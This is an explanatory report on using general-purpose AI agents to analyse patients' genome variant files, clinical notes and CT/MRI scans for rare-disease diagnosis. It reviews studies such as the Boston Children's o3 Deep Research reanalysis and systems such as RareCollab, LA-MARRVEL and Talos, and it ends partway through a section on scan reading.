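# AI analysis of a patient's genome, clinical history and scans, and the safeguards needed before clinicians rely on it

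## What is in a patient's record and why one reader cannot cover it

AI analysis of a patient's record means giving an AI model a person's DNA sequence, written medical history and scans, and asking it for a diagnosis, a risk or a next test. These are general-purpose models, trained on a broad range of text, code and images rather than for one medical task. By 2026 they could work on a job like this for hours, running programs and searching databases. Whether clinicians can rely on the results is harder to establish, and depends largely on what the data are like.

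### The genome, the history and the scans

A genome is a person's complete DNA sequence, written in four chemical letters. Laboratories compare each new genome with a reference sequence, an agreed standard of about 3.1 billion letters. According to *The average individual genome*, a survey of nearly a million sequenced genomes, the reference contains 19,871 genes that carry instructions for proteins. The exons, the parts of those genes kept in the finished RNA copy, total about 84 million letters, under 3% of the reference.

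Software aligns the sequencing machine's output with a reference genome and lists every place where the person differs. Each difference is called a variant, and the list is the variant file (VCF), which has a row for each variant and includes measures of its quality. In *Whole‐genome sequencing analysis of Japanese autism spectrum disorder trios*, a study of 57 children and their parents, the average person had 3.77 million variants after quality filtering. About 65,000 of each person's variants were rare, with a frequency below 1%, and about 72 per child were new, meaning that neither parent had them. Looser filters and other ancestries bring the total closer to 5 million.

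Only a very small subset of variants affects health, according to *Human Genomic Variation*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). It is hard to know which ones. The National Academies' *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026) reports that Kyle Farh of the sequencing company Illumina told a workshop that more than 99% of variants have no known clinical meaning. Finding the cause of a disease therefore means finding one or two variants among millions, most of which no expert could interpret. Price is no longer a barrier to including a genome in the record. Sequencing one cost more than $1 million in 2007 and now costs a couple of hundred dollars, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Gene Hunting with o1-pro*.

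The clinical history is everything staff have written down or measured, including visit notes, laboratory results, prescriptions, letters between doctors and discharge summaries. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already in a patient's electronic record on each arrival at the emergency departments of one US health system. In 2006, the year the system went live, the median was 5 notes. By 2022 the medians were 359 notes and 58,662 words, and in the last 13 months of the data, the notes for nearly one visit in five were longer than *Moby-Dick*. The count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports, and anything written at another hospital.

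That last omission matters because patients' histories are fragmented. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), test results, family history and descriptions of symptoms can sit in databases that use different identifiers, formats and vocabularies, and even specialists miss diagnoses because linking them is so difficult. Moving data between systems can also remove detail. Melissa Haendel, who works on rare-disease data at the University of North Carolina, showed the National Academies workshop how a common method of translating codes turns "mesocardia", a heart that sits in the middle of the chest, into "congenital heart disease". A person or AI system working from the translated record cannot see the detail that might have identified the syndrome.

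Scans are the bulkiest part of the record. A CT or MRI scanner produces a stack of cross-sectional images called slices. A chest CT covering 30 centimeters at one-millimeter spacing has 300 slices, and one study may include several passes. Hospitals store the images in DICOM, a standard file format that also includes the scanner settings and the position and thickness of each slice. Each pixel in a CT file records how strongly the tissue blocks X-rays, on a scale much finer than the shades of gray a screen can show, so a radiologist adjusts the display once for lung and again for bone. Most other doctors never open the images and read only the radiologist's report, which may be half a page.

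### Models, agents and harnesses

A general-purpose model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. An agent is a model that works in steps, running code, searching and using other tools until it finishes a task. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies. They describe the underlying model as supplying language, image interpretation and reasoning, and the agentic system as organizing those abilities around a goal. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, limits what it may do, and checks and records its work.

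A patient's variant file is too large to paste into a chatbot. Models read text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and each model can accept only a limited number at once. Patterson and colleagues found a median of 98,308 tokens of notes per emergency visit in 2022. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model when they wrote, had a limit of 128,000, and at least a quarter of the charts would have exceeded it. Several newer models accept a million tokens, enough for the notes in all but about the longest 4% of charts. But a file of 3.77 million variants, at a conservative thirty tokens a row, comes to more than 110 million tokens.

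An agent can analyze the file without the model reading all of it. The model writes a short program, for instance one that keeps only very rare variants that a child has and neither parent has. The harness runs the program on the file and returns the matching rows, perhaps a few dozen. The model then looks up the genes in a database, searches for papers on them, goes back to the clinical notes to check whether the child has the kidney trouble expected from one of those genes, and writes another program. With scans, it can open the DICOM files, measure a lump in millimeters, or pass the images to a specialized program that outlines organs.

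With an agent, ordinary code does the counting and filtering, so the arithmetic is exact and a second person can rerun it. But the agent also decides which parts of the record matter. When someone pastes text into a chatbot, that person has already made this choice, and has often pasted a colleague's conclusion, such as the radiology report without the images. An agent makes the choice itself and then works only from what its programs return. If its filter removes every row of doubtful quality and the answer was in one of those rows, the output will look just as tidy. Much therefore depends on the harness. One way to tighten it, described in Corpas (2026), is to package published genomics methods as ready-made programs with fixed software versions and safety limits, so that the agent picks a method rather than improvising one.

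### The argument from time

A doctor reading at 250 words a minute would need almost four hours to read the median emergency chart of 2022 in full. Patterson and colleagues note that emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour. That leaves about 20 minutes per patient for everything from the physical examination to the discharge instructions, with a few minutes at most for the chart.

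Clinics are only slightly less rushed. In *Physicians’ Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, a survey of 302 doctors, 58% of cardiologists and 64% of general physicians reported spending 3 to 10 minutes in the record before a visit. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observers timed 211 visits. In-person appointments averaged 23.9 minutes, and clinicians spent about a third of that time reading or writing in the record. Complex charts take longer to review. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians each reviewed three complex cases and took an average of 24 minutes per case, about the length of an entire in-person appointment, with times ranging from 9 to 57 minutes.

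Specialists in rare disease spend far longer than this on a hard case, but even they have limited time for each patient. OpenAI quotes Catherine Brownstein, a geneticist at the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's Hospital, as saying "The bottleneck is time." Memory is another limit. Alan Beggs, the center's director, says that he and other researchers "can't possibly keep 8,000 different diseases in our heads."

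Even the number of rare diseases is unsettled. For four decades the usual figure was about 7,000, but Haendel told the National Academies workshop that current work puts it above 10,000. Searching a database only partly helps. Of those 10,000 diseases, about 1,600 appeared in just one of five commonly used databases and 333 appeared in all five, so a doctor who searches one good source and finds nothing has not ruled out much.

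Genetic knowledge also changes after a patient is tested. A laboratory may report a child's genome as inconclusive, and two years later researchers link one of the child's variants to a disease, leaving the report out of date. Reanalysis, meaning a fresh examination of stored genetic data after knowledge or methods have improved, would catch this. But every unsolved patient needs it repeatedly, and hospitals accumulate a backlog. The case for AI agents is strongest here because the work is repetitive, the files already exist and usually nobody would otherwise look at them again.

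Specialists already divide the reading of a patient's record. A radiologist goes through the slices of a scan, a laboratory geneticist works on the variant file, and each passes a summary to the doctor in charge. But rarely does anyone reopen an old scan because a gene has come under suspicion. An agent that can do this offers something new, though it should be compared with a team rather than one tired physician. The word counts also overstate how much there is to know, because notes have grown more repetitive as well as longer, and an experienced doctor who skims may miss less than the totals suggest. Some of what matters was never in the record, and as Haendel put it, "AI alone cannot fix discordant or missing data or knowledge."

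### Reading more, reasoning better, improving health

Clinicians' limited time supports the claim that an agent can read more of the record than they do. The agent could read more without reasoning better about what it has read or making patients healthier, though enthusiasts tend to infer both. The evidence for each of these claims comes from a different kind of study.

Agents can almost certainly get through more material than one reader, but text can pass through a model without affecting its answer, so tests need to check what the model left out. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 27 clinical uses and 4,363 ratings, when ChatGPT was connected to a hospital record. It does not name the model version. The result is reassuring about harm but is much weaker evidence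 of completeness, because a summary can seem safe and still omit the one old result that mattered, and OpenAI gives no rate of omissions.

The usual evidence that AI reasons better is a comparison with physicians on a fixed set of cases. Microsoft's diagnostic agent MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, reached the right diagnosis in up to 85% of 304 complex cases, against 20% for general physicians. The physicians worked without the colleagues and textbooks they would have in practice, and the cases were puzzles with known answers. Fan and colleagues classify 557 studies by how closely each test resembled real care. Their categories range from fixed question sets, through simulated workplaces and old patient data, to checks by outside experts or at other hospitals, and finally trials in working clinics. Most of the studies fall well short of testing in a clinic.

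Whether AI analysis improves patients' health is a separate question. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites a randomized trial in more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. It also cites forty trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy that raised detection of polyps and adenomas by more than 20%. These trials are well designed, but each tool does a single job on one kind of image, so the results are weak evidence about a general-purpose agent working on a whole record. Finding more cancers also does not establish that fewer patients die. A more relevant trial, covering nearly 40,000 patient visits at fifteen Nairobi clinics, found that a consultation tool built on the general-purpose model GPT-4o reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Comparable evidence is lacking for genomes. At Boston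 Children's, experts confirmed 18 diagnoses among 376 unsolved cases from leads produced by o3 Deep Research, but the researchers did not measure changes in care.

### Who uses these systems now

Research groups like the Manton Center were early users, and they are still the main ones working on genomic data with expert review at every step. Hospitals have mostly started with the written record. Since September 1, 2026, they have been able to connect Epic, a widely used record system, to ChatGPT for Healthcare, so that a clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit. The launch partners include Boston Children's, Memorial Sloan Kettering and UCSF. On November 16, OpenAI added agents that operate hospital software by clicking and typing. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, names the models as GPT-6 Astra and Luna. The uses in OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare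 teams* (2026) are largely clerical, such as referrals, discharge planning and getting insurance authorization for an MRI, rather than interpreting the scan.

Patients can already ask AI about their own records. In January 2026, Anthropic began letting people do this with Claude through a partnership with the startup HealthEx (Kahn, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, 2026). OpenAI opened a similar connection to US adults in July. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. At launch, the connection did not extend to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so people who want code run on their raw files have to arrange it themselves, as the technology executive Patrick Collison reports doing with his own genome in *Genome Agents*.

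Some of these patients are right. Nephi Walton, a geneticist at Wake Forest University, told the National Academies workshop about a mother with no medical or computing background who used a language model to work through her child's findings, then asked the pediatrician to test a single gene. The test confirmed the diagnosis she had reached. Nobody knows how many others asked for a test and were wrong. Topol writes that there are still no objective data on the benefit or harm of giving patients direct access.

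## How an agent searches a genome for the cause of a disease

The mother in Walton's story ended up with one gene to ask about. An agent that starts from a variant file similarly has to narrow about four million variants to a handful that a geneticist can check by hand. Laboratories worked out most of the steps before language models could help, and ordinary software still removes nearly all of the variants. The model's judgment matters mostly near the end, when a few thousand or a few dozen variants remain and the differences between them are hard to write down as rules.

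### From four million rows to a short list

The search begins with a check of data quality. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short overlapping fragments, typically covering each position about 30 times, and the variant file records how many fragments showed the changed letter. A variant inherited from one parent should appear in about half of them. If it appears in 3 of 40, it is probably a reading error or a change that only some of the body's cells carry. Fixed software applies thresholds to these numbers. *RareCollab* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that also flags insertions and deletions next to long repeats, where alignment often goes wrong. A language model can make such checks too, but it needs instructions to do so. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), the OpenAI geneticist Suyash Shringarpure explains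 that o3 made the same mistakes as human analysts with this kind of data, so the team added warnings to the prompt about positions covered by few fragments.

Next, software looks up each variant in gnomAD, a public collection of sequences from several hundred thousand people, and discards any whose frequency exceeds a set limit. A variant that one person in fifty carries can hardly be the cause of a dominant disorder that affects one child in 50,000. The limit is looser for recessive disorders because they require a damaged copy from each parent, so a variant on 1% of a population's chromosomes produces only about one affected child in 10,000. At a limit of 1%, about 65,000 rows remain for the average person in the Japanese study described earlier. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a study of practice in Australian genetics services, notes that the growth of such collections has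 repeatedly supplied evidence against variants once linked to disease.

Software then works out what each remaining variant does. A program such as Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor identifies the gene it falls in and its consequence: an early stop signal, a shift in the reading frame, one amino acid swapped for another, a disturbed splice site, or no change to the protein. Other programs estimate how damaging the variant is. CADD combines many kinds of evidence into one score, AlphaMissense scores amino-acid swaps, and SpliceAI predicts changes in how the cell cuts and joins the RNA copy. These programs are fixed, though some are AI models narrower than the agent. They have much less evidence to use for variants outside the exons.

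ClinVar, a public database at the US National Institutes of Health, shows whether anyone has classified the variant before. It holds more than four million interpretations submitted by laboratories and other groups. Software can easily look up a variant, but reading the entries takes judgment, because submissions conflict and some are old or give no reasons. RareCollab passes the records to a language model, which assigns one of four labels, from "Against" to "Convincing". The search depends heavily on whether someone has already documented the variant. RareCollab put the right gene first in 62% of test cases with all its evidence, but in 39% when Qi and colleagues removed the earlier documentation on each variant.

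The steps so far use little information about the patient's illness. Software next compares the patient's signs and symptoms, coded as standard phenotype terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), with the terms for each gene's known disorders. Exomiser, a widely used program and a common benchmark in these studies, combines this overlap with the variant's rarity and predicted effect.

Turning clinical notes into codes can lose a lot of useful information. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, trained a model called RareSeek-R1 on rare-disease records and tested it on 4,306 other patients. The model ranked the correct disease first in 68.4% of cases when given full notes, but in only 19.2% when given just the codes that software had extracted from them. Much of the gap comes from clinical details in the notes,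 such as imaging findings or the response to a drug. Some of it comes from earlier genetic results, which the notes can include and which nearly reveal the diagnosis.

Unlike a simple overlap score, a language model can also give more weight to an unusual symptom than to a common one, or take into account that the patient lacks a feature found in every known case. RareCollab lets its model label a candidate "Impossible" on those grounds and drops it from the ranking. This seems too strict for young children, whose features may not have appeared yet.

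The inheritance test is nearly pure logic, and fixed software does it well. The software compares the child's sequence with both parents' sequences to find variants that neither parent has, and genes in which the child inherited one damaged copy from each parent. In boys, it also looks for variants on the single X chromosome. Without the parents' sequences, software often cannot determine whether two variants in a gene are on different copies, which would disable both, or on the same copy, which would leave the other working.

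*LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which conventional ranking software put the gene AP4M1 first because the patient's variant was very rare and had a high damage score. But the disorder linked to AP4M1 is recessive, and the patient had only one altered copy. Claude Sonnet 4 moved AP4M1 down for that reason and raised the true cause, CHD8, from thirteenth place to first.

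In literature search, the model does most of the work that a geneticist would otherwise do. Catherine Brownstein says that people searching PubMed, the main index of medical papers, reach page four of the results and think they have done a great job. In one old case, o3 Deep Research went to page 30. The patient had vitiligo, pulmonary hypertension and a heart defect in which the two great arteries are swapped, and the model proposed the gene S1PR1 as the cause. It had found a paper from about 2000 suggesting that the gene has a role in vitiligo, and several more on the same biological pathway. Brownstein at first rejected the idea but now takes it seriously, though it remains a hypothesis that laboratory work has yet to confirm.

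Finally, the model writes a justification that sets out the variant, the inheritance pattern, the match with the patient's illness and the papers it relied on.

An agent with access to the raw file can also write the early filters itself, but it then sets the thresholds, which may change between runs. A reviewer therefore needs the code and the number of rows removed at each step, as well as the final answer.

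### Drug response and polygenic scores

Some questions about a genome can be answered without most of this search. Drug-response genes often affect how fast the body activates or clears a medicine. People with two non-working copies of CYP2C19, for example, respond weakly to the clot-preventing drug clopidogrel. Software with fixed rules works out which version of the gene the person has on each chromosome, and a published guideline gives prescribing advice for that pair. The model adds little beyond flagging that the patient takes the drug. If the sequencing machine fails to read a position, an ordinary variant file has no row for it, so the position can be mistaken for normal.

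A polygenic score combines the small effects of many common variants, including those that the frequency filter removes. An agent calculates it by multiplying the number of copies of each variant by a weight from population studies and adding the results. The score can change someone's estimated risk of a common condition such as heart disease, but it rarely explains a rare disorder. Most scores also predict less well in people whose ancestry differs from that of the study population, so even a correctly calculated score can be misleading.

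### Scoring the evidence

Clinical laboratories classify variants using 28 criteria that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015 (the ACMG/AMP criteria). Each criterion has a code that shows whether it is evidence that a variant is pathogenic or benign, and how strong that evidence is. PVS1, the code for very strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic, applies when the variant is expected to destroy the gene's function and losing that function causes the disease. Codes starting with PS mark strong evidence, PM moderate and PP supporting. Codes starting with B mark evidence that a variant is benign. Laboratories combine the codes to place the variant in one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign.

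Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the rules for combining codes behave much like a calculation of odds, and in 2020 they turned them into points. Supporting evidence for disease earns 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, while benign evidence subtracts points. The evidence then changes the odds by this factor:

odds = 350^(points/8)

One very strong item multiplies the odds by 350, and each single point roughly doubles them. The method starts from a prior probability of 0.10, so the probability that the variant is pathogenic is:

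probability = (0.10 × odds) / (0.10 × odds + 0.90)

Six points give odds of about 81 and a probability of 8.1 / (8.1 + 0.9), or about 0.90, which is the threshold for likely pathogenic. Ten points give odds of about 1,514 and a probability of about 0.99, enough to classify the variant as pathogenic. A variant with five points reaches 0.81 and stays in the uncertain class.

The prior of 0.10 is an assumption about the variants that laboratories usually assess. It does not apply to an agent that searches thousands of variants and presents the strongest candidate. If only one in a thousand of those variants was pathogenic, six points would bring the probability to about 7%. The formula also treats each piece of evidence as independent. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*, a 2026 review, warns that computational predictions may be correlated, so three damage scores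 that agree should not earn three points. A high total means only that the variant can cause disease. Many healthy people carry one pathogenic copy of a recessive gene, and the same variant in a patient would score 10 points even if it had nothing to do with the patient's symptoms.

Models sometimes misapply the codes. For CHD8, the gene that Claude Sonnet 4 rightly moved to first place, the explanation published by Lee and colleagues lists PM1, PM2, PP3 and PS4. These add up to 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 9 points, which makes the variant likely pathogenic. But PS4 is for variants that are more common in patients than in unaffected people, and the model used it for a good match with the patient's symptoms. Such a match belongs under PP4, worth 1 point, which lowers the total to 6. PM1 requires a mutation hot spot or a critical part of the protein, and the model's only reason for using it was that CHD8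 is a critical autism gene. Removing PM1 leaves 4 points, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.68 that the variant is pathogenic and places it in the uncertain significance class.

The symptom match was also weak. The model described the disorder's pointed chin as "opposite but related" to the patient's short chin, yet rated the overall match excellent. It identified the right gene through poor reasoning, which a reviewer who checked only the ranking would have missed.

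### The Boston Children's study

*LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech et al., NEJM AI, June 18, 2026) tested a general-purpose model on cases that specialists had failed to solve. The researchers, from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI, used o3 Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's o3 that searches the web and writes a report with references.

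The model received a table of variants that a human analyst had already filtered. Alan Beggs describes the full table as having perhaps 500,000 rows, with 20 to 30 columns of information on each variant. The analyst removed the common variants, leaving between 1,000 and 10,000. For each of these, the model was given the rarity, predicted effect, ClinVar class and signal quality across the family. It also received phenotype terms, age and gender, and sometimes a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. Most cases included both parents. The study therefore tests the later steps of the search, after people and software had eliminated most of the variants. Shringarpure hopes that models will eventually take the full genome file and medical record, but says "We haven't benchmarked that."

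The team tested the model on cases with known answers. In a mixed set of rare conditions, the model found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 cases. For neuromuscular disease, it was right in both runs for 45 of 57. In 15 cases with long-read sequencing, which reads DNA in much longer fragments, it named the correct gene every time and both disease-causing variants in 12. These results are somewhat inflated because the team used the same cases to refine its prompts. A model with web access may also find a published report of a solved case.

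The team then gave the model the 376 unsolved cases, many of which several laboratories and specialist teams had already examined. Beggs says the model usually proposed two to six candidates per case. At least two team members reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP criteria and settled disagreements by consensus. A finding counted as a diagnosis only if it was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified clinical laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family. All 18 diagnoses met that standard.

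| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8% to 16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in children | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7% to 40.5% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9% to 7.5% |

Early psychosis has the highest yield, but that figure is based on only two diagnoses. Its confidence interval is 1.7% to 40.5% by the exact method, which Jaech and colleagues used, and about 4% to 38% by the less conservative Wilson method. Neither interval supports a claim that the model works better for psychosis than for muscle disease. The groups also differ in how often a single gene is the cause, which probably explains much of the low yield among sudden deaths.

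OpenAI reports that someone outside the research team had already made 7 of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the record the team reviewed. The other 11 diagnoses, 2.9% of the cases, were new. The 7 rediscoveries are still useful as a blind test, because they were correct and the team did not know the answers. They also point to a record-keeping problem that can be fixed without a reasoning model.

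One of the less routine new diagnoses was for a child with psychosis, whose variant table contained a run of low-quality calls on chromosome 22. When one copy of a stretch of DNA is missing, the sequencing machine reads about half as many fragments there, so quality measures tend to fall. The model connected this pattern with the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems and proposed a 22q11.2 deletion, the usual cause of DiGeorge syndrome. The table didn't list this deletion, but further genome sequencing confirmed it. A strict quality filter would have removed the evidence. Still, standard tests for missing segments usually detect this deletion, so a hospital could also have found it with conventional software.

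In two other cases the model proposed a pair of genes, although the prompt had asked for a single cause. Variants in LAMA2 and FOXP1 together helped explain one patient's muscle and developmental problems. The team also traced the muscle weakness of a woman named Kyra to HSPB8, though its form did not quite fit the gene's best-known disorders. Her weakness began at age 9, and she learned the diagnosis about a week before turning 28.

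The researchers did not measure the burden of false leads, the cost, the time saved or clinicians' effort. As a rough estimate, if the model proposed two to six candidates in each of 376 cases, reviewers had 750 to 2,250 suggestions to check for 18 diagnoses. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) quotes the researchers' figure of six to ten minutes per case, which appears to cover the model's work but not the review that follows.

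Reviewers could also see the model's confidence scores. In the solved cases, its lowest score averaged 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or unsure, so the scores helped the team decide where to look first. But they were not calibrated probabilities, and true answers with low scores may have received less attention. Studies of how reviewers behave when shown AI answers suggest that this risk should be taken seriously. The researchers did not systematically test several kinds of variant, including structural changes, repeat expansions and variants deep inside introns, the stretches between exons. The study did not include OpenAI's newer models, including the life-science model GPT-Rosalind.

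### Systems built for rare disease

Several groups have built systems for this task, most of which rely on a language model but restrict its inputs and possible answers. RareCollab first uses conventional software to pick about 44 genes per patient. A small open model, GPT-oss-20B, then assigns fixed labels to four kinds of evidence separately: symptoms, ClinVar records, predicted damage and RNA. A scoring step combines the labels. In 119 solved cases from the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, RareCollab ranked the right gene first in 62% and among the top ten in 94%.

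Much of that performance comes from how the system divides the work. When Qi and colleagues gave the same model all the evidence on a gene in one prompt, it ranked the right gene first in only 14% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, ranked the right gene first in 33% of cases and in the top ten in 79%. For privacy reasons, it received only the symptoms and gene names, so the comparison does not show that RareCollab would beat a strong general-purpose model with the same data. The test also left out patients whose disease-causing variant the software had failed to detect, who may be the patients who most need a new method.

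RNA evidence helps identify the cause of a disease. One patient had two damaging variants in a gene called NBAS, one of them deep inside an intron. Exomiser ranked the gene nineteenth. RareCollab ranked the two variants first and second even without database evidence, partly because the patient's RNA suggested that the cell was skipping an exon. RNA helped raise the rank of the right answer in 42 of the 119 cases. For patients with only DNA data, RareCollab still placed more than 90% of the right genes in its top ten in each of three patient groups.

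LA-MARRVEL, the system that corrected the CHD8 ranking, uses Claude Sonnet 4 to reorder the top 100 genes from a conventional program called AI-MARRVEL. It runs the model ten times and combines the lists by a voting method, which makes the order more stable. It ranked the right gene first in about 78% of cases, compared with about 50% for Exomiser and 12% to 15% for Claude on its own. However, of the 229 cases where AI-MARRVEL had already ranked the right gene first, LA-MARRVEL moved it down in 20, or about 9%, so a laboratory using it should keep the original ranking visible.

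RareSeek-R1 was more accurate when it combined sources. Yang and colleagues tested it on 147 patients with clinical notes and a list of suspicious variants from exome sequencing. It named the right disease first in 31.2% of cases with notes alone, 47.7% with variants alone, and 57.5% with both. Adding a search of a structured database that links variants, genes, symptoms and diseases raised this to 77.0%, compared with 40.8% for Exomiser using variants. The search added only two points when the model had notes alone. Up-to-date knowledge seems to help most when there is a specific variant to look up.

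Two other systems have more limited evidence on genomes. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Hygieia, which uses GPT-5 to propose a diagnosis and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check it. Because of privacy concerns, Hygieia suggests genes from symptoms and notes without reading the patient's variants. It beat three physicians, but on just 23 questions. Its reported 60% advantage over the best physician at choosing genes is based on ten of those questions. If the 60% is a relative gain, it could mean eight right answers against five.

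DeepRare accepts free text, phenotype terms or a variant file and ranks possible diagnoses from a list of 3,134 diseases. It has more than 40 specialized tools, according to the *Nature* paper that presents it, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026). Ten rare-disease specialists checked its references in 180 cases and rated them 95.4% accurate on average, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). This is good evidence that DeepRare rarely invents citations, a common weakness of language models, but it can still cite a genuine paper in support of the wrong diagnosis.

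These systems can't be ranked by their percentages, because RareCollab and LA-MARRVEL choose among genes, RareSeek-R1 names diseases, and each study used its own patients. Most of the results also come from solved cases. Qi and colleagues ran RareCollab on 500 undiagnosed patients and found about two well-supported variants in each, but they report no confirmed diagnoses from them. The Boston Children's study is stronger on this point because it includes laboratory confirmation.

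### What a general-purpose model adds to fixed rules

Talos, which uses no language model, may be the strongest competitor to agents for reanalysis. Developed by a group that includes Australian researchers, the Broad Institute and Microsoft, it reruns fixed rules on stored genomes each month. It checks every variant against two regularly updated databases, ClinVar and PanelApp Australia, which lists genes with good evidence for each disease. It then tests whether the variant fits the expected inheritance pattern and, where possible, the patient's symptoms. After the first run, it reports only variants whose evidence has changed.

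*Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) reports tests of Talos on 1,089 people. With data from both parents, Talos found 90% of the known diagnoses and returned about 1.3 variants per case. It then led to 241 diagnoses among 4,735 undiagnosed people, a yield of 5.1%. Of these, 78 came from new links between genes and diseases, 54 from new evidence on particular variants, and 109 from better methods of analysis. According to Microsoft's *Talos*, accredited laboratories confirmed all 241 diagnoses.

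Talos is also cheap and quick. Preparing 1,000 genomes cost about $11, and later monthly runs produced one new variant to review per 200 patients. On average, a patient's diagnosis came 32 days after new knowledge appeared in a public database. An Australian clinical laboratory plans to run Talos monthly on eligible undiagnosed patients' data going back to 2019, according to VCGS's *Automated reanalysis using Talos*.

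The yields of 5.1% for Talos and 4.8% for o3 Deep Research are hard to compare. Many of the Boston patients had been through repeated expert review, so their cases were probably harder, and the 4.8% includes rediscoveries. Reanalysis by any method tends to find something. A pooled analysis of 29 studies, cited in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, found a yield of 10% after about two years. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate, semi-automated program at Boston Children's. That program found candidate diagnostic variants in 2% of reviewed cases, according to Base by Base's *Episode 314*.

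Several of the 18 Boston diagnoses involved variants that public databases already listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Brownstein says some became obvious once researchers linked the gene to a disease. Talos looks for these changes and can also handle large deletions if the laboratory's software has detected them. A language model is an expensive way to find such cases and is less predictable than Talos.

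The model is more useful when a variant has no database entry yet. By design, Talos misses some recessive variants that human analysts had classified from family patterns or laboratory experiments but that lack support in ClinVar. A model can read those experiments. It can also consider two genes at once, accept an unusual form of a known disorder, or interpret a run of poor-quality calls. The more interesting Boston cases are of these kinds, but there are only a few.

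Nobody has yet reported running both methods on the same unsolved patients. A useful trial would run Talos first, give the remaining cases to a current model, and count both the confirmed diagnoses and the false leads that reviewers had to check. Until then, it is unknown how many of the 11 new Boston diagnoses a set of fixed rules would have missed.

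## How models read scans and how accurate they are

The evidence in a scan is a visual pattern that a person or a model has to recognize, whereas software can reduce a variant file to a few dozen rows without anyone looking at the data. Before a general-purpose model can read a scan, a person or an agent has to convert it into images that the model accepts, and the choices made in that conversion limit what the model can find.

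### From DICOM files to pictures

A CT or MRI often arrives as a folder of several hundred DICOM files, one for each slice, with uninformative names. The agent writes a program that reads each file's header, groups the files into series and sorts each series by slice position. Grouping is needed because one CT study may show the same organs before and after an injection of contrast dye, and an MRI study usually contains several series with different scanner settings. If the program sorts by file name instead, the slices may end up in the wrong order without causing an error.

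Coding agents can process scan files and build software to display them. According to *Tech CEO says he made his own MRI viewer using AI* in Radiology Business, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lutke, had Claude process the files from his annual MRI and build a browser-based viewer because the supplied software ran only on Windows. Anyone scrolling through a viewer will notice scrambled slices, but a patient can't check an interpretation of the scan as easily.

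The agent also has to choose how to convert scan values into shades of gray. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, with water at 0, air at about −1,000 and dense bone above 1,000. An ordinary picture file has only 256 shades of gray, so the agent picks a range of units, called a window, and spreads the shades across it. Anything below the window appears black and anything above it white. A bone window for a head CT might span 2,800 units, so each shade covers about 11. An early stroke can darken the brain by only a few units, so it may be invisible in that picture. A brain window spans about 80 units and spreads a 3-unit change over nine or ten shades. MRI has no such fixed scale, so the agent has to set the range from the images themselves.

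The agent can then show the model some of the pictures or run a specialist imaging program on the whole stack. Many of these programs label every point in the scan as, for example, liver, tumor or background, and ordinary code counts the points with each label to calculate a volume in milliliters. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 publications on both approaches in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They note that the older specialist programs each do one job, so a program that outlines organs cannot write a report. They also warn that an agent can run a program successfully without having picked the right one or understood its output. A tumor program may return a plausible volume even when the agent has given it the wrong series.

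### What a few flat pictures leave out

Most multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, never receive the full 3D scan. Ye and colleagues found that they usually work from selected flat images, a compressed version of the scan or text from the radiologist's report. These inputs can be enough when one or two images contain the deciding evidence, as with an obvious fracture, but not for judging how far a tumor extends, how it relates to nearby blood vessels or whether it has changed since the last scan.

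If an agent picks 20 evenly spaced slices from a 300-slice chest CT, the slices are 15 millimeters apart, and a nodule 6 millimeters across has only about a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The agent could choose better slices only if it already had some idea where to look.

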